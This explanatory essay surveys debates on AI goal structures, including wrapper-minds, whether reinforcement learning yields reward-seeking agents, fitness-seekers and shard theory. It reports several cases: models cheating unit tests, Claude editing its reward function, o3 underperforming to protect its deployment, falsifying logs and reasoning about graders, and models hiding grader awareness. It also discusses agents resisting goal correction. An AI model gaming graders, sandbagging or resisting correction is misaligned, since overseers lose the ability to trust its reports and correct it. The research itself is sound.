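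The remaining case is a language model that gets its goal from a prompt. The commenter lc sketched a short program that queries an oracle for the computer command that will lead to the most paperclips, runs that command, and repeats forever. Such a program seems to be a wrapper-mind. Replacing the oracle with a language model gives something that resembles a common way of running these models as agents, in which a program repeatedly sends the model the same instruction with an update on what has happened since.

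Pope granted that an oracle able to pursue any goal on request would make a wrapper easy to build, but doubted that a trained system's values can be separated so cleanly from its ability to find good plans. On this view, a system trained to be competent at many goals would by default have many goals, and it would be hard to replace them all with the one in the prompt. If so, the prompt may not control what the model does, even though it is fixed. The model might refuse the instruction, reinterpret it, or drop it after reading a persuasive web page. In each case, the model's own thinking would be correcting the goal set above it. A fixed prompt makes a wrapper-mind only to the extent that the model treats the prompt as beyond question.

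### Why a fixed goal could be dangerous

Nostalgebraist's second post begins its case against wrapper-minds with what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues a slightly wrong goal. Suppose people care about ten things and split a budget of 100 units equally among them. An AI takes over the budget with a goal that matches theirs except that it leaves out the tenth thing. Spending on that thing does nothing for the AI's goal, so the AI moves those 10 units to the other nine, which now get about 11 each, and the tenth thing disappears.

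Another commenter, Donald Hobson, disagreed, arguing that if you like X, Y and Z and the other mind likes X and Y, the result is probably still pretty good for you. That depends on what Z is. Suppose the goal includes nine of the ten things people value. If the missing one is birdsong, many people would give it up for 11% more of everything else, but if it is breathable air, the other nine are worth nothing without it. Whoever writes the goal may not know whether they have left out something like birdsong or something like air.

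People make mistakes about their goals too, but they can notice and change course. A wrapper-mind might realise that its goal is as naive as an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship and still pursue it exactly as before. It would also resist having its goal corrected. In a standard example that Dearnaley used, Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. An agent that judges every proposed change by its current goal will refuse changes to that goal for the same reason, including the ones its builders need to make.

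Openness to persuasion may be worth less than it sounds. Pope expected AIs trained on complex tasks to be morally uncertain by default, but thought it less likely that people could persuade an AI much smarter than they are. It may already have considered anything they could tell it. Hobson pointed out that a changeable goal can also change for silly reasons, and imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Human minds can change their goals in response to reasons, which nostalgebraist admired, but an agent without a wrapper can still lack this ability.

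nostalgebraist went further and called wrapper-minds the enemies of everyone, including each other. This seems overstated. As quetzal_rainbow noted, if one maximiser has a 60% chance of winning a war against another, the two can simply divide the universe in that proportion. If the war would destroy a fifth of everything, the stronger side can expect 48% from fighting and 60% from the deal. But this bargain depends on both sides having some chance of winning, so it is little comfort to people facing an AI far stronger than they are.

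### Whether an aligned one would be good to have

Nesov agreed that human values don't have the wrapper structure and that an unaligned wrapper-mind would be a disaster, but argued that people might still want to build an aligned one eventually. If wrapper-minds are the best agents at achieving goals, they would also be the best at achieving humanity's. Never building one would then give up most of the good that the universe's resources could do.

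A fixed goal seems a bad fit for people whose values change, so Nesov proposed putting the change inside the goal. The AI would aim at whatever a civilisation would decide it wanted after reflecting for a very long time, and would have to work out what that was. This goal would be fixed only in the way that "whatever people mean by a paperclip" is fixed. Nesov tentatively suggested using a language model that tells detailed stories whose characters make the decisions. The difficulty, which Nesov called insurmountable, is starting with a model that hasn't already degraded human values beyond hope of alignment.

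The commenter interstice accepted that a mature civilisation should act like a wrapper-mind, but didn't think it had to be built like one. Many humanlike AIs might reach the same result by bargaining with each other. People might still be able to live with the bargain if the design of those AIs had small errors, whereas small errors in a wrapper-mind's utility function could destroy everything of value. interstice offered this as an intuition. It is plausible, but it assumes that people's interests have some weight in the bargaining.

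Turner doubted Nesov's premise that wrapper-minds are best at achieving goals, at least if they work by searching all possible plans for the one that some utility function scores highest. Any procedure for scoring plans makes mistakes, and such a search will find them. Suppose the procedure mistakenly scores one plan in 10,000 higher than any sound plan could score. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of these, while an agent that considers a million will find about a hundred and pick one of them.

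*is alphago actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* offers a guess along these lines to explain why AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at the board game Go, plays better with a policy network that just matches patterns. If the value network fails to recognise a lost position, a search that relies on it may prefer moves that keep the loss hidden over moves that improve the chances of winning. Several replies favoured the more mundane explanation that the policy network saves the search from wasting time on bad moves.

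Someone who shares Nesov's view could answer that a capable wrapper-mind would find and correct errors in its own scoring, because they would leave it with less of what it wants, such as paperclips or human flourishing. This answer works if the fixed goal is what the scoring procedure is supposed to measure. But if the goal is a high score, the agent has no reason to correct a mistake that raises the score.

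## Reward-optimisers: agents that want reward itself

A reward-optimiser is an agent that aims for a high score on the measure its training uses as reward. Reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. It keeps whatever brings in reward, but it can select a policy for the reward it earns without making that policy seek reward.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one pays 1 and the right one pays nothing. The policy takes no input and consists of two scores, one per lever. Both start at zero, so it pulls each lever half the time. Training uses the same policy-gradient update as for the robot and the crumpled can, but with a step size, or learning rate, of 0.5. If the policy happens to pull the left lever, the scores move to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of pulling left rises from 0.50 to

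$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{0.25}}{e^{0.25}+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.62$$

A second left pull brings it to 0.71, and after a few dozen the policy rarely pulls right. The training program used the payouts, but the policy is only two numbers, and neither represents reward. If someone froze the weights and swapped the levers, the policy would keep pulling left even though it got no reward.

### Turner's two claims

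Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* makes two claims. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward for its own sake and above everything else. The second is that a reward function doesn't express how good outcomes are. A designer who gives a robot one point per item of rubbish it collects has set up a schedule that strengthens some behaviours, but has not told the robot what a clean flat is worth. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, because such a schedule might happen to produce a robot that wants points.

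Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The point-seeking robot from the uncovered bin qualifies. So would a robot with a blind reflex to wave at any exposed sensor, since Turner's definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward. The narrower definition excludes the robot with the reflex because it requires a reward-optimiser to act because it expects reward.

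The argument about motives starts with how reward changes a mind. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens the thought "this will be so rewarding" only if the person was thinking it. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". An AI that has learned to put rubbish away may discover that a button triggers its cognition-updater. Pressing it would turn the AI into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is, which is a bad result for an agent that cares about rubbish.

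Pope pointed out that such an AI might still want to control the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. So an engineer who found the AI guarding its reward button could not tell from that alone whether the AI wanted reward or wanted to avoid it.

Turner argues that selection for high reward doesn't imply that agents that pursue reward will win, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the nine-cell corridor, for example, selecting for reward also selected for going right. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who mostly want other things.

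Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. Turner remarks that if they applied to people, anyone whose brain would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it. People can avoid this by never trying the drug, and a capable agent could also avoid trying the reward button.

These arguments work well against the inference from "trained by reward" to "wants reward". They give less support to Turner's forecast, because reward could be one of many possible targets and still become the agent's main one. The forecast depends more on the order in which an agent learns things. Turner expected the agent to care about rubbish before it knew what reward was, and to have motives that would compete with reward or resist it by the time it found out. Turner allowed that a generally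 intelligent agent would probably care about reward a little.

### The replies

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world to plan with. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argued that the claim fails even there. Gwern agreed that a network like the lever policy above only has a habit. But suppose the levers swap occasionally during training, and the same algorithm trains a recurrent network. This network carries a memory from one pull to the next and receives its past rewards as input. With its weights frozen, it will pull the wrong lever a few times after a swap, say five, and then switch to the other.

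To do so, it has to learn something equivalent to weighing evidence. Suppose the left lever has been giving a reward 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the chance that they have just swapped is 1 in 500. A miss on the left lever is four times as likely after a swap (80%) as without one (20%), so each miss multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After four misses in a row the odds are 256 to 499, and the left lever is still more likely to give a reward. After five they are 1,024 to 499, and the network should switch to the right lever. Nothing in the outer algorithm represents levers or swaps, but it has produced a system that uses its record of rewards to get more reward.

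Gwern's general point is that a learned system may optimise reward even if the algorithm that trained it doesn't. Evolution, for example, doesn't plan, but it produced people who do. Turner used evolution for the opposite purpose, but the two uses are compatible, because people plan a great deal but rarely for the sake of their genes. The lever example also challenges only part of Turner's forecast. Pulling the lever that pays is the whole task, so the example cannot show which the network would choose if reward and the task conflicted. To test that, someone would have to make the number the network receives differ from what the machine pays out.

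Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually select for systems that do this. His argument is about which motives training favours, not what the update rule does. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, mostly agreed with Turner but found parts of the essay too broad, and would have written that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

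Another commenter described how the change might happen. A curious agent that receives its reward as an input will eventually wonder what would happen if it tried to increase that number. Any tendency to answer "let's try" would then earn more reward. Pope replied that the algorithm can't reinforce an answer the agent never gives. Both could be right, because a curious agent might well give that answer once, which would let the algorithm reinforce it.

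Olli Järviniemi, another alignment researcher, praised the essay in a review, withdrew the review, and later reinstated it with a clarification. Järviniemi still agreed that it is not true by definition that a trained agent will optimise reward, but thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely. Järviniemi cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example, an Anthropic model that found ways to cheat on unit tests, the automated checks programmers use to see whether code works.

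### Why reward hacking doesn't settle it

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, discussed this kind of example in December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. The term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. Specification gaming means finding unintended ways to produce outputs that score well. For example, if a test checks that a function sorts 3, 1, 2, a model can write a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for that input and does nothing else. Reward optimisation means raising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking people have observed in language models is specification gaming, and that the 2022 essay was about reward optimisation.

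The distinction is sound, but it fits awkwardly with Turner's own 2022 definition. A model that hardcodes the answers seems to be choosing reward without completing the task, but that depends on what the model takes the task to be. If it wants the tests to pass, it has completed its task and wants something close to reward. To learn whether it wants reward itself, we would have to see it choose between passing the tests without reward and getting reward while the tests fail.

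A model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, also doesn't establish whether the model values reward for its own sake. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts in which AIs talk like that, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or valuing reward for its own sake. Only the last would make it the kind of agent the 2022 essay was about.

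Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence that models don't value reward for itself. In this study, Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and Claude modified it in 8 of 33,000 trials. But a reward-optimiser might also leave the function alone if it expected to get caught, or if it had never found that tampering increased its reward. Turner acknowledges that reward optimisation includes more than tampering and that nobody knows how to reliably test why an AI acted as it did.

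Turner has also withdrawn the argument based on the order of learning. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, long before its reinforcement learning begins. Adding a weight to a toy policy shows why this matters. Suppose a robot can bin a can or idle. One weight sets how strongly it favours actions that bin rubbish, and another sets how strongly it favours actions that it predicts will bring points. Both start at zero. The robot bins the can and gets a point, and at a learning rate of 0.5 both weights rise by 0.25. The probability of binning the next can is again 0.62, but half of the robot's preference for binning now comes from expected points. At an uncovered bin, where waving would bring points without tidying anything, this robot would choose waving over idling with a probability of 0.56. The second weight could not have grown if the robot had been unable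 to predict points.

Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To falsify the prediction, a published result must show a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, without anyone having trained or told it to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal. This last condition makes the prediction harder to falsify than the original claim, because an AI that always preferred reward to the task but never tried to influence the signal would meet Turner's 2022 definition without falsifying the prediction.

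### Reward, return and influence

Even an agent that clearly wanted "reward" could want any of several things. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), places them along the causal chain from an action to a model's use in the world. The action earns reward, the training program turns reward into a change in the weights, and the resulting model does useful work in deployment. Mallen calls an agent a fitness-seeker if it wants its behaviour to survive this selection, or wants something just before that in the chain. A model that has only learned to hardcode answers whenever the tests look broken is not a fitness-seeker.

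The classic reward-optimiser seeks reward on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward with the current one, so it needn't match a conversation. Some developers reward a model separately for admitting to its shortcuts, and a reward-optimiser could take a shortcut for one reward and confess to it for the other. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used in the training update, it would exploit the bug even if the tests failed and the logged score stayed low.

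Another kind of agent seeks return on the action. In basic policy-gradient training, the update strengthens an action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the rewards over three steps are 0, 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return equals that reward, so an agent that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode.

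An agent that cares only about the final reward and one that cares about the return on its current action can choose differently if the trainers score some actions separately. Suppose a coding agent gets 1 at the end if its program works, and its first action alone gets an extra 0.3 if the design looks elegant. A plain design works 90% of the time and an elegant one 70%. The first agent chooses the plain design because it is more likely to work. For the second, the plain design has an expected return of 0.9 and the elegant one 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so it chooses the elegant design. Mallen suggests that the second kind of agent might be less likely to take over, because it can achieve little with a single action and has no stake in the return on its other actions, but warns that it might still find ways to cooperate across actions.

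A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the model that does the work after training, and will give up reward for it. If developers offered a large reward for an action that would make them withdraw the model, an agent that seeks reward on the episode would take the action. An influence-seeker would refuse, which could make it look well behaved. A schemer would refuse too, but it wants influence as a means to some long-term goal, while the influence-seeker wants influence for its own sake and usually over a shorter period. Mallen expects real motives to be blurred mixtures of these types, and how likely each type is depends on what training favours.

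### Where there is no reward to get

Even if we know that the cleaning robot wants points, we can't predict from that alone what it will do in a home whose bin has no sensor. If it is certain that it can't earn points there, every action is worth the same to it, and its behaviour will come from habit or some weaker motive.

The robot probably won't be certain whether it is still in training. Suppose it sees a 2% chance that the home is really a training flat with a hidden sensor. If it wants only points, it will clean exactly as it did in training, because multiplying the value of every option by 0.02 doesn't change which is best. A robot with a second motive is harder to predict. Say it values binning an item at 1 in a training flat and saving its battery at 0.1 anywhere. If it weighs points by the chance that it is in training, binning is worth 0.02, so the robot idles to save its battery.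 If it instead acts as though it were in training whatever the evidence, which Redwood Research calls conditioning on being in training, binning is worth 1, so it cleans.

A robot that slacks off whenever it mistakes a training flat for a real home does worse in training than one that conditions. But training favours conditioning only weakly if training flats never look as real as real homes. Developers can avoid part of the problem by continuing to train a model while people use it, so that some reward is always available. That would not help with an AI that has gained full control of its own reward process. Mallen doubts that a concept like "reward" would still guide such an AI in any definite way.

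### What frontier models reveal about graders and scores

Developers have begun to publish figures on how often their models think about reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from before it received any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task presents. In one case, the model wrote about how to "maximize final reward" while filling in a survey about its own values. In another, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

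Over this stretch of training, which contained no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also appeared in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

o3 took a quiz on which it could deliberately underperform. Over the course of training, it talked more about being in an evaluation when it read that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it read that a low score would. If this talk were only a verbal habit, it should have increased in both versions. But underperforming to protect its deployment fits a model that wants influence, or wants to keep its abilities, at least as well as one that wants a high score. The model might also have guessed that the real grader rewards low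 scores.

Safety training had uneven effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the log test learned to be honest for good reasons or only learned not to write down its calculations. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

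A model can reason about a grader without caring about reward. The tidying robot could know all about the sensor and go on tidying. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect on behaviour by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader or some other authority, such as the user, preferred a certain coding style. They measured how far the copies' behaviour followed the grader, as a gap in percentage points. In o3, this gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. It averaged 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack.

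Late in training, o3's honesty also rose or fell depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. When a user asked one late checkpoint for a random odd number, it noticed a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. A wish to please the user does not explain these results well, because the experiment set the grader against users and developers. The results do suggest that beliefs about reward guide some of what these models do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, defines reward-seeking by how sensitive behaviour is to such beliefs. This definition would include both a model that wants approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants to avoid retraining.

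Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a tool that translates a network's internal activity into English. The translations can contain fabrications, so Anthropic checked them against simpler probes. In a version of the model that differed from the final one, Anthropic often found signs that the model knew a grader would judge its work, though the model almost never said so in its written output. A summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026) puts the share of training episodes with such signs at about 24% in the coding environments where models could most easily exploit a grader. In 6%, the awareness was exploitative, meaning the model was considering how to satisfy the grader. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues cite a figure of about 5% of sampled training episodes.

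When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of grader awareness, the model flagged fewer small decisions as judgment calls, advertised its virtue less, and earned less reward. Its coding solutions stayed mostly the same. Grader awareness was low in records of real use inside the company. These results fit a motive to please graders that operates mainly in certain training environments and mainly affects presentation. But when researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became rarer while grader awareness fell only modestly. So some of the habits are probably responses to how the task looks, much like the lever policy's habit of pulling left. Anthropic did not consider the findings cause for concern about the model's alignment.

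Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. That could happen whether or not their desire for reward grows, since more capable models find more loopholes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Oversight gaming is closer to what people fear, but an influence-seeker or a schemer could do it as readily as an agent that wants reward. The card also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. So if Astra's written reasoning seldom mentions graders, that is weaker evidence about its motives than it would be for an earlier model.

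## Agents with many goals that depend on context

If Anthropic's model had a motive to please graders, that motive affected its behaviour only in some situations. All of an agent's motives could work this way.

The cleaning robot that idles in a spotless flat is a simple example. It has no further goal, such as a clean flat, that it uses to choose between collecting litter and charging. If it sees litter when its battery is low, it acts on whichever motive is stronger. It can still plan, for example by searching for the shortest route to the charger when its battery is low, but it plans in order to satisfy the motive that started the search.

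### How reinforcement could build such an agent

Pope and Turner's shard theory (2022) is an account of how learning produces these motives, which they call shards. They developed it to explain human values. It starts from the process in Turner's pizza example, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Each rewarding event, such as a friend's smile after a joke, influences later decisions in similar situations, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc.

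David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes a simpler case. A baby gets a bright red lollipop from in front of it into its mouth, and the sugar triggers reward. The reward strengthens whatever computation connected "red disc in the middle of my view" to "reach for it". Later the baby happens to cry, and somebody brings the lollipop close enough to set off the reaching. The next reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, so the baby now has a short chain of behaviour that begins before the lollipop is within reach.

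As the baby learns more about the world, the motive can attach to the lollipop itself and no longer depend on seeing a red patch. In shard theory, motives influence planning by "bidding" for plans. A juice motive might bring the fridge to mind, because thinking of the fridge has led to juice before. The theory doesn't specify how the bids combine into a decision.

A toy version of the policy-gradient update shows how a motive can stay tied to its context. Give each motive $i$ a strength $w_i$, an activation $c_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation, and a number $b_i(a)$ for how much it favours an action. The score of an action is

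$$z(a,s) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(s)\, b_i(a)$$

and the policy turns scores into probabilities as the lever policy did. After action $a$ earns reward $R$, each strength changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\, R\, c_i(s)\,\big(b_i(a) - \bar b_i(s)\big)$$

where $\bar b_i(s)$ is the average of $b_i$ over the available actions, weighted by their probabilities. If a motive is inactive, $c_i(s)$ is zero and its strength stays the same.

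A robot that earns a point for binning a can while its battery is full therefore strengthens its litter motive but not its charging motive. Suppose that after much more training, the litter motive has a strength of 2 and the charging motive a strength of 3. When the battery is low and a can is in plain view, the robot has a 73% chance of choosing the charger. If the can is half hidden and activates the litter motive only to 0.5, that chance rises to 88%.

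But this toy model has the contexts built in. In a real network, training also determines what activates each motive, and the formula allows a motive to be active in every context. Shard theory predicts narrow motives because simple computations tied to particular cues lead to the early rewards. That is plausible for babies and small networks, but less obvious for a language model that already has general concepts before reinforcement learning starts.

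The theory also lacks an exact definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a network. One critic complained that it merely renamed the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Turner answered that people usually picture those heuristics as shallow and separate, whereas shard theory describes how they interlock and build up into intelligence. Because the theory is also an account of humans, it has to explain why political attitudes, for example, are partly heritable. Turner suggested that genes can affect how parts of the brain learn without specifying the values themselves.

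### Pope's distribution of values

Pope doubted that motives form a countable list. He imagined a network with three layers that gets rewards for manipulating people, for solving maths problems and for helping people. In the extreme case, each layer handles one task, and only the reward for that task changes it. The maths layer then never gets an update for manipulating or helping people, so it cannot come to value either. The network as a whole acts on a compromise between parts with different values.

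Real networks don't divide their work so neatly, and an update to one part also affects others. Pope therefore expected something closer to a continuous distribution over possible values, with shards as its dense regions. This distribution depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system meets new situations. On this view, asking for the agent's one true value makes no more sense than asking which sample from a bell curve is the true one.

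Pope concluded from this that if human and AI values are both distributions, they can partly overlap, and a small mismatch need not be catastrophic. But the harm also depends on which situations the mismatch affects. An AI that cares about people whenever it talks to them, but not when it allocates electricity, could share human values in most situations and still do enormous harm.

### The animal that could clone itself

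Ruthenis suggested that an agent pursuing a different stand-in for the rewarded goal in each environment was in effect pursuing one goal throughout. In reply, cfoster0 gave the example of animals. Hunger makes an animal eat, fear makes it run from predators, and care for its offspring makes it feed them. All of these motives track reproductive fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes the animal passes on, but it doesn't follow that the animal wants fitness.

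Suppose the animal would normally raise four young, each carrying half its genes, which is equivalent to two full copies. It then learns of a machine in the forest that would make 100 clones of it, fifty times as many copies. An animal that wanted fitness as such would abandon its burrow for the machine, but one moved by hunger, fear and care for its offspring would go on eating, hiding and feeding its young. Before learning of the machine, the two might have behaved in exactly the same way.

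Telling the second animal that all its motives serve fitness wouldn't change this, since it has no reason to prefer fitness to the things it already cares about. Its reaction does depend on what those things are. Newborn clones might look and smell enough like its young to trigger its care for offspring, so it might feed clones it came across without any urge to make more. A person who longs for a child might find cloning attractive for reasons unrelated to genes. The test also works only if the animal understands what it is told, so we can't learn what rabbits want from a rabbit that ignores the machine.

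### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for contextual goals in a network that another group had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it sees the whole maze at each step. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

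When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout of the maze.

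The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the mouse's choice even after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps it would have to walk, which counts against the idea that it was just trying to get cheese quickly. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began, reasoning that cheese that looks close should activate a cheese motive more strongly. The team's first account of the work, a forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, adds that cheese near the top-right corner attracted the mouse most. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but wouldn't make a two-square detour in another, where the cheese was further from the corner. Another factor had the opposite sign to the one the team expected, and they could not explain why. They also withdrew their initial description of the mouse's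 goals as "cheese" plus "top-right corner", because in some mazes it went to neither.

Mini and colleagues then edited the network's activity as it ran, without retraining it. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of these visibly tracked the cheese. The researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

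They also recorded the difference in activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it at every later step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. A similar edit strengthened its tendency to go to the corner, and the two edits together produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not weaken its tendency to go to the corner.

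A commenter on the forum post asked why the edited channel should count as part of a motive, when it might just hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motive must reduce to parts that don't look like motives, and that a circuit which draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is counts as one. That is a reasonable definition, but the edits show where the network stores the cheese's location more clearly than they show why the mouse goes there. Researchers who study language models also have to separate beliefs from goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a model's internal map of a grid world because an agent that misses its target may be acting sensibly on a wrong map.

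Later work on the same mouse is consistent with it having a bundle of goals, but also with a simpler explanation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines a channel near the end of the network that pushes the mouse upwards. When this channel was highly active at a fork in a training-like maze, the way to the cheese was up more than 99% of the time, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was outside its usual block, the mouse still went up in 95% of such cases, although the cheese lay that way in only 39%. Switching the channel off in smaller mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

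The post concludes that many components each push for a direction and that the last layers add up these pushes. A commenter recognised this as the shard-theory picture. Another reading is that the mouse has a single goal, the cheese, and a faulty sense of direction that never needed correcting during training. The effect of straight-line distance is some evidence against this reading, but a faulty sense of direction could also depend on how things look.

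Separate goals also don't need separate circuits. A University of Cape Town master's thesis, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied a smaller network that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. With all the locks removed, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. The network used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activity. Adding one constant to all the activity in a layer made the agent go for the green key first in up to 94% of trials. A search of that network for a separately located "green key shard" would probably have failed, even though the agent could pursue the green key.

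### Could a bundle cope with a wholly new setting?

The tests that moved the cheese still took place in mazes. In a really unfamiliar setting, an agent's contextual motives might all stay inactive, or the wrong ones might activate. To press this point, Ruthenis used the example of an agent trained on thousands of different games. When the agent meets a new game, it explores, works out the rules and arrives at a suitable goal. Something inside it must produce the right goal for each game, and Ruthenis argued that this amounts to pursuing a single goal, or something very close to it, in every environment.

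cfoster0 replied that a bundle of learned motives could do the same job. If everyone in the new game carries a gun and wears red or blue, the agent recognises the pattern from earlier games and tries shooting at the other team. Perhaps the way to win is actually to stand still for 30 seconds, or to pile up the guns and set fire to them. No agent could know that without trying things and seeing what works, so an agent with one fixed goal has no advantage in guessing.

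An agent that wants to win might have an advantage after a wrong guess, because it has a reason to keep looking when shooting fails. A bundle of context-dependent goals needs some motive to keep exploring. Training on thousands of games could well supply one, such as a pull towards anything that looks like winning. But that motive would be active in every game, so the bundle would be hard to tell apart from an agent that wants to win.

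Pope thought a bundle could also acquire new values where its old ones gave no guidance. Someone whose values amount to "don't steal" and "be nice" has little basis for choosing between charities. They might try utilitarianism, find that it sometimes conflicts with their older values, and use it only for questions about charity. This makes a bundle adaptable but harder to predict, since the new value didn't exist beforehand.

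### Is a bundle just one complicated goal?

A sceptic can describe any of these agents as having a single goal with many clauses, such as "bin litter if it is in view, charge if the battery is low". Some evidence favours a single ranking. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one target and then another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and gave every object one score, so that

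$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy, although nothing in the training had required the agents to be so consistent.

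However, the scores are averages over many mazes. The cheese-seeking mouse would also have a single average preference for cheese over the corner, and that average would hide the influence of distance. Brown and Young also found that after training on a second target, agents still favoured features that only the first target had. This suggests that the ranking itself grew out of separate preferences that accumulated during training.

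Turner argues that there is a real difference because a motive needn't cover every possibility. A parent who says "I love my child unconditionally" may find that the feeling disappears when they imagine a machine turning the child's brain into Napoleon's. In Turner's view, the love activates when the parent thinks of someone enough like the child they came to love, and the parent's mind never contained a rule for other cases. A defender of the single goal would say that the goal had always included an exception for this one.

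The two descriptions can also imply different behaviour, at least in agents that foresee changes in their own motives. Suppose that in the hall the robot values saving its battery at 2 and binning an item at 1, but in the kitchen, with litter in view, it values binning at 3. It can lock the kitchen door from the hall. If it judges only by its present motives and predicts that it will spend its battery on litter once inside, it should lock the door. A robot with one complicated goal that values binning in the kitchen at 3 would use that value in the hall too and leave the door open, though the two robots would behave identically if they could not lock it.

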